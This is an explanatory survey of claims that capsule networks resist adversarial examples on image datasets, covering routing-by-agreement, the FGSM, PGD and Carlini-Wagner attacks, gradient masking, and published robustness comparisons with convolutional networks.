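# Capsule networks and reconstruction-based defences against adversarial examples

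## The claims for capsule networks and how such claims are tested

A capsule network is a neural network that classifies images using capsules, which are groups of units that together output a vector or a matrix rather than a single number. Each capsule represents an entity, such as a pen stroke or a whole digit. Its output values, called pose parameters, describe how that entity appears in the image, for example its position, slant or thickness. Capsules pass their outputs to higher layers through routing-by-agreement, an iterative procedure that gives more weight to predictions that agree with one another. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton of Google Brain published the design in 2017 as an alternative to the convolutional neural network (CNN), then the standard image classifier.

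An attacker can make an image classifier give a wrong answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Between 2018 and 2020, Hinton and several co-authors made three claims about how capsule networks handle such pictures.

The earliest claim is that capsule networks are harder to fool than CNNs. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) attacked a capsule network and a CNN and found that the same amount of tampering reduced the CNN's accuracy far more. They limited the claim to attackers with full access to the model. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than a CNN on adversarial images made using a different CNN. In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) disputed even the limited claim, reporting that capsule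 networks are in general no more robust than CNNs.

In November 2018, the same three Google researchers turned to detecting adversarial examples. A capsule network can include a second network that rebuilds the input image from the pose parameters of the winning capsule, the class capsule that determines the prediction. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) claimed that these reconstructions expose attacks. If a slightly altered 4 is classified as a 3, they argued, the image rebuilt from the capsule for 3 tends to match the input badly. Qin, Frosst, Hinton and colleagues (2019) tested the idea at greater length in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*.

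The last claim concerns attacks that the detector misses. To escape detection, an attacker needs an image that the network can reconstruct well from the wrong class, and Frosst and colleagues had already noticed that such images often look like real members of that class. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) call an attack "deflected" when people also assign the resulting image to the attacker's target class. The network's classification then matches the human one, so it is doubtful that the network has made an error.

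These are all claims about what an attacker cannot do, so they are only as credible as the attacks used to test them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that a successful attack sets an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to get. A failed attack establishes neither bound, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

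### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, no stronger at any point than the smallest step of an 8-bit image encoding, and a large CNN then classified the picture as a gibbon. They attribute the error to many tiny changes adding up. If a unit multiplies $n$ input values by weights of average size $m$ and sums the results, an attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the sum moves by about $96m$, although no single value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

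Without some limit, an attacker could swap the picture for another one. Testers therefore fix a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, which in most of the capsule experiments is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel in the image, but each by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so a pixel at level 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. (This is a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm.) Other experiments measure the change by the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, or by the number of altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception exactly.

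Budgets differ a good deal between datasets. Qin and colleagues (2020) allowed 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and 16/255 on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 76/255. This is less permissive than it seems, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or paper and people can still read the digits. Still, because the budgets differ, success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 do not measure the same difficulty.

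Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong class chosen by the attacker, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. In 2019 experiments by Qin and colleagues, a simple attack on one of their CNNs succeeded 85% of the time when untargeted and 16% of the time when the target class was chosen at random.

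The remaining condition is how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the full model, including its parameters, and can compute how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and in these experiments usually attacks a substitute model, then tries the resulting images on the real one. The results depend heavily on the substitute. Qin and colleagues trained one with the same architecture as the target. Hinton and colleagues attacked their capsule network with images made on a CNN, so their attacker knew less about the target.

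### FGSM, PGD and related attacks

Nearly all the attacks in this literature use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how poorly a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns image $x$ its correct label $y$. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the image to increase it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does so in a single step:

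$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, and each entry's sign gives the direction to move that value to raise the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for the target.

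Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With step size $\alpha$ and step number $k$, the rule is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

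Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. In their 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments, Qin and colleagues used steps of 2.55 levels and a budget of 8, so a pixel that kept moving in one direction reached its limit on the fourth step. They ran 200 steps, which left plenty for pixels to reverse direction as the gradient changed.

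The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio takes the same small sign steps from the unaltered image and clips the result to stay within the budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for the smallest change, often measured by Euclidean distance, that produces the wrong class.

Taking repeated steps can make an attack much more successful. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, targeted FGSM attacks on the CNN succeeded 16% of the time, while targeted PGD attacks succeeded 95% of the time. Mądry and colleagues also found evidence that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack. They restarted it from 100,000 random points within the budget around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. They therefore conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand other attacks that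 rely on gradients alone. However, they tested only networks without capsules, and the losses may not cluster in the same way in a network that routes its votes iteratively.

PGD is also the basis of the main rival to architectural defences, adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples made against it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave FGSM images half the weight in the training loss and cut a network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues framed the aim as a min-max problem, in which training seeks the parameters that minimise the expected loss when an attacker has already chosen the worst permitted change to each image. They trained on PGD images, and in 2017 their best models classified more than 89% of MNIST images and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. A capsule network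 that resists attack without such training would be attractive, because making fresh adversarial examples throughout training takes a lot of computation.

### Scoring an attack and a detector

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. An attack's success rate is the share of attempts that change the classification as intended. Defences that include a detector are also measured by the undetected rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that both succeed and evade the detector, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags.

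Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on images that the model had classified correctly. Fifty change the predicted class, and 34 of those 50 pass the detector. The success rate is 50% and the undetected rate is 34%. If the attack was untargeted, robust accuracy is also 50%. After a targeted attack, it may be lower than the success rate suggests, because an attempt that misses its target can still cause the model to choose a third class. Qin and colleagues measured figures close to these in 2019 for a capsule network on MNIST.

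If 50 of 100 attacks fool the classifier and the detector catches 16 of those, the undetected rate is 34%, but the detector has missed 68% of the successful attacks. A low undetected rate can therefore come from a classifier that is hard to fool, a good detector, or both, and readers can distinguish these only if the success rate is also reported. Earlier work on detectors had reported the true positive rate, the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. Qin and colleagues chose the undetected rate instead because they argued that a defence has no need to flag attacks that have already failed.

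A detector that flags every image has an undetected rate of zero, so the false positive rate has to be considered too. Frosst and colleagues, and later Qin and colleagues, set the threshold so that 95% of clean validation images fell below it, which meant that their detectors wrongly flagged about 5% of clean images. If a system is rarely attacked, most alarms at that rate would be false.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

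Every attack described so far relies on the gradient. A defence can therefore score well because its gradients are of little use for finding misclassified images, even though such images still exist close to the originals. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident, for instance when numerical error turns small gradients into zeros.

Tests can make a weak defence look strong, as they did with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on every image. They also broke the defence by transfer, making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and applying them to the distilled one.

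Transfer attacks are a useful test for gradient masking because they don't need the defended model's gradients. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a model that resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones is probably masking its gradients. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this pattern in networks adversarially trained with FGSM and attributes it to gradient masking.

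Hinton and colleagues checked their capsule network for gradient masking. Its gradient contained a smaller share of zeros than the CNN's did, and its values were smaller by about two orders of magnitude, compared with sixteen orders in a known case of numerical failure. This is reasonable evidence against the crudest form of masking, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and a gradient a hundred times smaller has the same signs. But it doesn't show whether the signs pointed in useful directions. The capsule network also had no advantage against transferred images, which is what one would expect if masking explained the white-box result, although weaknesses common to both kinds of network would explain it equally well.

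The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Two papers did most to make such attacks a requirement. Qin and colleagues credit Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper on bypassing ten detection methods with the rule that a detector must be tested against an attack written for it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed, in Qin and colleagues' summary, that many published defences owed their results to obfuscated gradients and that attackers with full access could get around them. After both papers, another detector found 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, but an adaptive attack soon reduced that to below 2%.

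The capsule researchers accepted the rule and wrote adaptive attacks on their own detectors. In 2020 Qin and colleagues also ran two sanity checks on their attack. Its success rate had almost levelled off after 200 steps, and it reached 100% once the budget exceeded 50/255, as it should when the attacker can redraw most of the image. Such checks catch a broken attack but are much less likely to catch a mediocre one, and researchers who have just built a defence are not ideally placed to break it.

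Standardised attack suites now do part of this job instead of the defenders. Robey's 2024 dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (online September 2025), reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, with 100 iterations and five restarts. None of the papers behind the three capsule claims used AutoAttack. It would not settle all of the claims, because it targets only the classification. A detector that compares an image with its reconstruction also needs to be tested against attacks that target both the classification and the reconstruction.

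## How a capsule network classifies an image

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built a small network to read MNIST digits. The network has a layer of small capsules meant to represent parts of a digit and a layer of ten larger capsules, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Gu (2022), in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, calls it the most popular version of the capsule design, and researchers who attack capsule networks often use it or a variant with more convolutional layers at the front.

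### From pixels to votes

Suppose the input is a handwritten 4, stored as a grid of 28 by 28 grey levels. It first passes through two convolutional layers, which move small learned filters across their input and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The first layer has 256 filters of 9 by 9 pixels and produces a 20 by 20 grid of responses for each. The second layer also has 256 filters of 9 by 9, but it moves them two positions at a time, so the grid for each filter is only 6 by 6.

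At each of those 36 positions the network now has 256 numbers, which it groups into 32 vectors of 8. The resulting 32 × 6 × 6 = 1,152 vectors are the primary capsules. Sabour and colleagues intended each one to stand for a fragment of the image, such as a stroke, with its 8 values describing the fragment's pose. The network learns which fragments to use during training. The design assumes that each type of fragment occurs at most once at any position, since one vector cannot describe two strokes at once.

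Each primary capsule then predicts the output of every digit capsule. If $u_i$ is the output of primary capsule $i$, its vote for digit capsule $j$ is

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i$$

where $W_{ij}$ is a learned matrix that turns 8 values into 16. There is a separate matrix for every pair of primary capsule and digit, so one image produces 11,520 votes.

The matrices are meant to capture how a part relates to a whole. If a capsule's values describe the position and slant of the upright stroke in a 4, multiplying them by a suitable matrix can give the position and slant of the whole 4. The capsules for the other strokes produce the same prediction through their own matrices. Tilting the 4 changes the positions and slants of all its strokes together, so the predictions still match. Strokes that do not form a 4 should produce predictions that differ from one another.

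Before it computes the votes, the network is a conventional CNN with its outputs regrouped. The layer sizes imply that, without the reconstruction network, it has about 6.8 million parameters, with about 5.3 million in the second convolution and 1.5 million in the vote matrices. In the MNIST network, routing has no learned parameters of its own and takes only the votes as input.

### Routing by agreement

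A digit capsule combines its 1,152 votes in a weighted sum, $s_j$, and then rescales the sum to give its output, $v_j$:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert}$$

The rescaling is called the squashing function. It keeps the vector's direction and brings its length below 1, so that the length can serve as the probability that the digit is present. Sums of length 0.5, 1 and 3 become outputs of length 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

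The weight $c_{ij}$ is the coupling coefficient. The network computes it from a running score $b_{ij}$, or logit, with a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the ten digits, so each primary capsule's weights add up to one. If a capsule that detects a stroke assigns more weight to the 4, less remains for the other digits, such as the 9.

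The scores start at zero. After computing the outputs, the network measures how well each vote agrees with the capsule it went to, using the scalar product of the two vectors, and adds the result to the score:

$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

It then recomputes the coupling coefficients and the outputs. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) describes this as a loop of four steps: compute the couplings, sum the weighted votes, squash the sums, and update the scores. Sabour and colleagues suggest three passes. More passes increased the network's capacity but tended to make it overfit the training images.

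Suppose, for example, that there are three primary capsules and two classes, A and B, and that each vote has two components. All three capsules vote (1, 0) for class A, but they vote (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) for class B. With two classes and all scores at zero, every coupling coefficient is 0.5. The weighted sum for A is (1.5, 0), which squashes to a length of 0.69. For B, the first two votes cancel, so the weighted sum is (0, 0.5), which squashes to a length of 0.20.

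The network then updates the agreement scores by taking the scalar product of each vote with the corresponding output. Each vote for A scores 0.69. The first two votes for B are at right angles to B's output and score 0. The third scores 0.20, because B's output consists only of that vote. The softmax then moves each capsule's weight towards A, though slightly less for the third capsule.

| Pass | Coupling of capsules 1 and 2 to A | Coupling of capsule 3 to A | Length of A | Length of B |
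|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Every agreement score starts at zero, so in the first pass the softmax gives each of the ten digits a weight of 0.1, whatever the image. The network updates the scores only after computing the outputs from these weights, so if it stops after one pass, it never uses the update. A was already ahead of B in the first row of the table only because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when added. Sabour and colleagues also allow starting scores learned in training, which could make the first weights unequal, but those weights would still not depend on the image.

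A network with one pass is therefore much closer to a conventional one. Its digit capsules add up fixed multiples of the primary capsules' values, as any fully connected layer does, and then squash the result. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) treats a capsule network without routing as one that takes a plain average of the votes. On clean MNIST digits, Sabour and colleagues found little difference between one pass and three. The test errors were 0.34% and 0.35% respectively without the reconstruction network, and 0.29% and 0.25% with it. Routing mattered more on images of two overlapping digits, where the error fell from 7.5% with one pass to 5.2% with three.

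### The prediction and the margin loss

The network predicts the digit whose capsule has the longest output vector. The ten lengths don't have to add up to 1, so an image of two overlapping digits can produce two long vectors. The 16 values in the longest vector describe how that digit is drawn. Sabour and colleagues changed these values one at a time, reconstructed the image, and found that one of the 16 almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled the thickness of the strokes or a local detail, such as the size of the loop in a 6.

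Training uses a margin loss, which the network computes for each digit $k$ and then adds up:

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\, 0.9 - \lVert v_k\rVert)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\, \lVert v_k\rVert - 0.1)^2$$

Here $T_k$ is 1 if digit $k$ is in the image and 0 otherwise. The loss penalises a correct capsule shorter than 0.9 and a wrong capsule longer than 0.1. The factor of 0.5 gives absent digits less weight, because otherwise the loss from the nine wrong capsules would shrink all the vectors early in training. If A is the correct class in the example above, the total loss falls from about 0.048 after the first pass to about 0.012 after the second.

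When the correct capsule is longer than 0.9 and all the others are shorter than 0.1, the loss and its gradient are both zero. This doesn't harm training, but an FGSM attack on this loss, used to test the network, would have no gradient to follow on the images the network classifies most confidently. This is a form of gradient masking.

The design worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks combined had a test error of 10.6%, about what CNNs had achieved when first applied to it. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the images' backgrounds, which vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model, because a capsule network tends to account for everything in an image. Adding a "none-of-the-above" option to the votes helped.

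### Routing by expectation-maximisation

In 2018 the same researchers, Hinton and colleagues, replaced this routing procedure and listed three faults in the earlier version. First, using length as a probability required the squashing function, which they considered unprincipled. They argued that it ruled out any sensible quantity for the routing to minimise. Second, the measure of agreement, which they describe as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, hardly distinguished a good match from a very good one. Third, transforming a pose vector of $n$ values requires a matrix of $n^2$ parameters.

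In the new version, each capsule has a 4 by 4 pose matrix, $M_i$, and a separate activation, $a_i$, which gives the probability that the entity is present. A vote is the product $V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$, where $W_{ij}$ is also a 4 by 4 matrix. The transformation therefore needs 16 parameters, whereas transforming a 16-value pose vector would need 256.

The routing treats the votes as points and looks for clusters among them. It models each higher capsule $j$ as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a variance in each of the 16 dimensions. It fits these Gaussians using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method that alternates between two steps. The first holds the assignments of votes to capsules fixed and computes the mean and variance of the votes assigned to each higher capsule. The mean becomes the capsule's pose. The second recomputes the assignments, so that each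 lower capsule gives more weight to active higher capsules whose Gaussian fits its vote well. Hinton and colleagues normally ran three iterations.

A higher capsule becomes active if its votes lie close together:

$$a_j = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\lambda\big(\beta_a - \sum_h (\beta_u + \log \sigma_j^h)\sum_i R_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. $R_{ij}$ is the share of vote $i$ assigned to capsule $j$, $\sigma_j^h$ is the spread of the votes in dimension $h$, $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$ are learned constants, and $\lambda$ is a factor that increases over the iterations. As the spread shrinks, its logarithm falls and the activation rises, so an excellent match produces a higher activation than a good one.

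Agreement had a much larger effect in this network than in the MNIST one. Hinton and colleagues tested it on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys in five classes, taken from many angles. The error rate was 9.7% with one iteration, 2.2% with two and 1.8% with three, but rose to 3.9% with five. The network also classified images from new viewpoints more accurately than a CNN. Hinton's team stopped training it when it matched the CNN on familiar camera angles, at 3.7% error, and tested both on angles that neither had seen. The CNN misclassified 20% of those images and the capsule network 13.5%.

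*The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) gives an objective function for the older routing procedure, which had been criticised for lacking a sensible one, and proves that the procedure converges. This agrees with Sabour and colleagues' experiments, in which the scores barely changed by the fifth pass. However, the coupling coefficients can still converge to values that favour the wrong class.

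### Why agreement might resist an attack

A capsule compares many incoming predictions with one another, whereas a unit in a standard network compares one incoming vector with its learned weights. Hinton and colleagues call this comparison among predictions "high-dimensional coincidence filtering". Agreement in many dimensions rarely happens by chance. If an unrelated prediction had a one in ten chance of landing near a cluster in each of 16 independent dimensions, it would have a one in $10^{16}$ chance of landing near the cluster in all of them.

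The argument for robustness follows from this. To turn a 4 into a 9, an attacker has to make many votes for the 9 agree on a single pose. Disturbing a few votes should achieve little, since they would point in different directions and routing would give them less weight. Neither of the Google group's 2018 papers develops this argument. Frosst and colleagues only mention that capsules activate when incoming vectors agree, and then that the architecture resists white-box attacks. The argument still appears in recent work. *CapsFake* (2025), which describes a capsule network for detecting AI-edited images, claims that routing can filter out inconsistent or noisy contributions and so make it harder for adversarial perturbations to affect the capsules. The routing in *MSPCaps* (2025) likewise selects the most coherent capsules for voting.

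The argument fits the 2018 routing better than the 2017 routing, even for accidental noise. The 2017 update formula uses the full scalar product, which increases with a vote's length as well as its alignment. Suppose the third capsule in the earlier example voted (0, 5) for class B instead of (0, 1), with every other vote unchanged. B would lead by 0.86 to 0.69 after the first pass and by 0.96 to 0.65 after the second. One long vote would outweigh three that agreed perfectly, and routing would widen B's lead because the long vote determines B's output and therefore agrees with it.

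### Why a gradient attack can move the votes together

There is a more general gap in the argument. It treats a perturbation as noise that would have to produce agreement by luck, but an attacker who follows the gradient doesn't depend on luck. Every step from pixel to output is differentiable, including the routing. Hinton and colleagues train their network by passing gradients back through all the routing iterations, and a white-box attacker can do the same. For a single pixel value $x$, the effect on a class capsule's weighted sum is

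$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x} = \sum_i \left( c_{ij}\,W_{ij}\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x} + \hat{u}_{j|i}\,\frac{\partial c_{ij}}{\partial x}\right)$$

The first term is the change in the votes and the second is the change in their weights. Both are sums over all the primary capsules, so the gradient takes every vote into account. When the attacker moves each pixel in the direction that lengthens the capsule for 9, the changes in the votes add up along that capsule's output. Following the gradient therefore produces the consistency that was supposed to be hard to achieve. Competition between the classes can also help the attacker, since any weight that a primary capsule shifts to the 9 comes from the other digits, including the 4.

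The layout of the MNIST network makes this easier. Each primary capsule takes input from a 17 by 17 pixel patch, and the patches overlap so much that every pixel in a 7 by 7 block near the centre of the image feeds all 1,152 capsules. The individual changes can also be tiny. If every vote for a digit moved by 0.01 in the same direction, at the starting weight of 0.1, the weighted sum would move by about 1.15, enough to take a capsule from a length of zero to 0.57. Goodfellow and colleagues had also explained the weakness of ordinary networks by small changes adding up. How far an attacker can align the votes in a real network depends on its learned filters and matrices and on the perturbation budget, so the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment.

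Votes can also agree because of unreliable features. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with $\gamma$-capsules* (2018) argues that capsules under both kinds of routing rely on features that help classify clean images but can be altered by a small perturbation, and reports accuracy close to zero for both under a strong PGD attack on MNIST. If many primary capsules depend on such features, their votes will agree on a clean image and can agree just as strongly on a wrong answer after the attack. Gu similarly traces adversarial vulnerability to the difference between the features that networks use and those that people use. In a capsule network, the convolutional layers extract those features before any voting.

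In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) studied how an attack changes the votes. They trained a capsule network with the 2017 routing on CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between each vote and the output of the capsule that received it. They count a vote as positive if it points broadly the same way as the output, negative if it points the opposite way, and an abstention if the two are at right angles. On clean images, most votes for the correct class were positive. After a PGD attack, most votes for that class were close to abstentions, while the positive votes for the leading wrong class had become longer and received larger coupling coefficients. The routing still gave more weight to votes that agreed, but the attack had changed which class they agreed on.

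The capsule network nevertheless withstood the attack better than a comparable CNN. Gu, Wu and Tresp conjecture that this is because routing obfuscates the gradients the attacker relies on. If they are right, an attacker with more accurate gradients could move the votes further within the same perturbation budget.

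## Capsule networks under attacks designed for convolutional networks

Researchers developed FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on networks without capsules. These attacks need only a gradient, which capsule networks also provide, so testers can run them unchanged on both kinds of network. Several groups have done this since 2018, with conflicting results. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) described capsule networks as more robust to white-box attacks than CNNs, with the qualification "under popular attack protocols".

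### The original white-box result

Hinton and colleagues ran their tests on smallNORB, a dataset of toy photographs in five classes, where random guessing is right 20% of the time. Their capsule network used EM routing and had 310,000 parameters. The CNN had 4.2 million parameters in two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they chose it after an extensive search over filter sizes, channel numbers and learning rates. The capsule network misclassified 1.8% of clean images and the CNN 5.2%.

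They attacked both networks with untargeted FGSM, targeted FGSM and the basic iterative method. They chose FGSM because its only setting is the perturbation budget, so it is easy to compare models whose gradients differ greatly in size. The capsule network did much better in every white-box test. Under untargeted FGSM, the CNN's accuracy was well below 20% at a budget of only 0.2, while the capsule network's stayed at or above 20% at every budget they tried.

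That floor of 20% is less reassuring than it looks. A large perturbation that only destroyed the image's content would leave accuracy around chance, so accuracy below chance means that the attack is steering images away from the correct class. A white-box attacker allowed a large enough perturbation should be able to push accuracy to zero, so the floor suggests that a single gradient step was a poor way to find the capsule network's errors. The iterative attack should do better, and Hinton and colleagues report that the capsule network withstood that too, but they don't give the number of steps.

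The loss function may also have weakened the test. Hinton and colleagues trained the capsule network with a "spread loss", which penalises any wrong class whose activation comes within a margin of the correct one. The margin grows to 0.9 during training. Once the correct class leads all the others by more than that, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so an untargeted FGSM attack on this loss has no direction in which to change the image. However, the capsule network's gradient contained fewer zeros than the CNN's, so this probably affected few images.

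None of this protection carried over to the black-box test, in which the attack images came from a different CNN.

Hahn, Pyeon and Kim (2019), in *Self-Routing Capsule Networks*, made a similar white-box claim for a design that drops agreement. Each capsule has its own small routing network, which predicts the capsule's coupling coefficients without comparing its votes with those of other capsules. They tested it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and smallNORB against networks with the 2017 and 2018 routing procedures, changing only the final layers. Self-routing withstood white-box attacks better and required less computation. *Learning with Capsules* points out the drawback that the learned routing parameters fix the coefficients, so the network has less freedom to adjust them to each image.

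This weakens the argument that capsule networks resist attacks because of agreement among votes. If a capsule network that ignores agreement is more robust than one that depends on it, the robustness probably comes from something else.

### Attacks with no limit on the perturbation

Michels and colleagues set up a fairer comparison in 2019. They trained a CNN and a capsule network with the 2017 routing on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. They adapted the capsule architecture to each dataset, and the two networks' clean accuracies were within 0.25 of a percentage point of each other on every dataset. They measured how far, in Euclidean distance, an attack had to move an image before the network misclassified it, rather than setting a perturbation budget. A larger distance means a more robust network, provided that the attack is good at finding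 small perturbations.

They used the Carlini-Wagner attack with a randomly chosen target class. It searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ and $t$ is the target. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the target's score overtakes the highest of the others, until the target leads by $\kappa$, which Michels and colleagues set to 1. A binary search finds the smallest weight $c$ that still produces an adversarial example.

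A capsule network outputs lengths between 0 and 1, while a CNN outputs unbounded scores, so Michels and colleagues converted each length $F$ into a score, $Z = \mathrm{arctanh}(2F-1)$. A length of 0.5 becomes 0 and a length of 0.99 becomes about 2.3. The conversion helps because the attack's objective still depends on the scores when the network is confidently right, whereas the margin loss used to train the capsule network is flat in that case.

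Their other three attacks work differently:

- DeepFool is untargeted. It treats the network as linear near the current image, calculates the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, takes it and repeats.
- The boundary attack is also untargeted but uses no gradients. It begins with a heavily perturbed image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original by a random walk along the boundary.
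- The universal attack builds one perturbation for many images by averaging FGSM steps, and stops when accuracy falls below 50%.

The table gives the average size of the perturbation, with the CNN's figure first and the capsule network's second.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.40 / 1.82 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.23 |
| Boundary | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 1.38 / 0.72 |
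| DeepFool | 1.07 / 2.02 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Universal | 6.71 / 11.45 | 2.61 / 5.31 | 2.46 / 8.59 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Michels and colleagues concluded that sufficiently sophisticated attacks fool capsule networks as easily as CNNs. On MNIST, however, all four attacks needed a larger perturbation to fool the capsule network than the CNN. On CIFAR-10, three of the four needed a smaller one, and the boundary attack needed only about half as much. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Michels and colleagues also concluded, more cautiously, that it is hard to decide which kind of network is more vulnerable, and this fits their results better.

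An untargeted attack such as DeepFool should need a smaller perturbation than a targeted one because its task is easier. This was true for the CNNs on every dataset. On the capsule networks, however, DeepFool needed a larger perturbation than the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, even though the Carlini-Wagner attack also had to give its target class a clear lead. DeepFool therefore almost certainly missed closer misclassifications, probably because a linear approximation describes a network with iterative routing badly. The capsule networks' apparent advantage under DeepFool on those three datasets is due more to the attack's limitations than to the networks' robustness.

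The universal attack, which relies on FGSM, gives similar evidence. The capsule network needed a larger perturbation than the convolutional network on every dataset, 3.5 times as large on SVHN. Under the boundary attack, which uses no gradients, the capsule network was weaker on every dataset except MNIST, where it led by about 6%. Gradient masking would produce an advantage like this, which is largest against single gradient steps and mostly disappears when the attacker ignores gradients. The results don't prove masking, because the boundary attack's perturbations were much larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so it too had stopped well short of the closest error.

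Michels and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples made on one type of network worked on the other. Carlini-Wagner examples produced the intended class less than 4% of the time, which is unsurprising because the attack looks for the smallest change that works on one particular network. Universal perturbations transferred much better. Those made on a CNN worked on capsule networks more often than those made on capsule networks worked on a CNN, although the latter were larger. A capsule network is therefore vulnerable to an attacker who has only a CNN to practise on, as Hinton and colleagues had found on smallNORB.

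### How the choice of CNN changes the ranking

A claim that a capsule network is more robust than a CNN needs to specify which CNN. *CapsAttacks* (January 2019) compared a capsule network with a 5-layer and a 9-layer CNN on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of road-sign photographs in 43 classes. The extended journal version, *SeVuc* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2023), adds a comparison on CIFAR-10 between DeepCaps, an 18-layer capsule network, and ResNet20, a 20-layer CNN.

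The attack is black-box, but the attacker can see the network's output probabilities. In each round, it picks 100 pixels in the most varied parts of the image, where people are least likely to notice a change. It tests whether raising or lowering each value would help the target class more, then alters the 20 most promising values. It repeats these steps until the total change exceeds a limit meant to represent what a person would notice.

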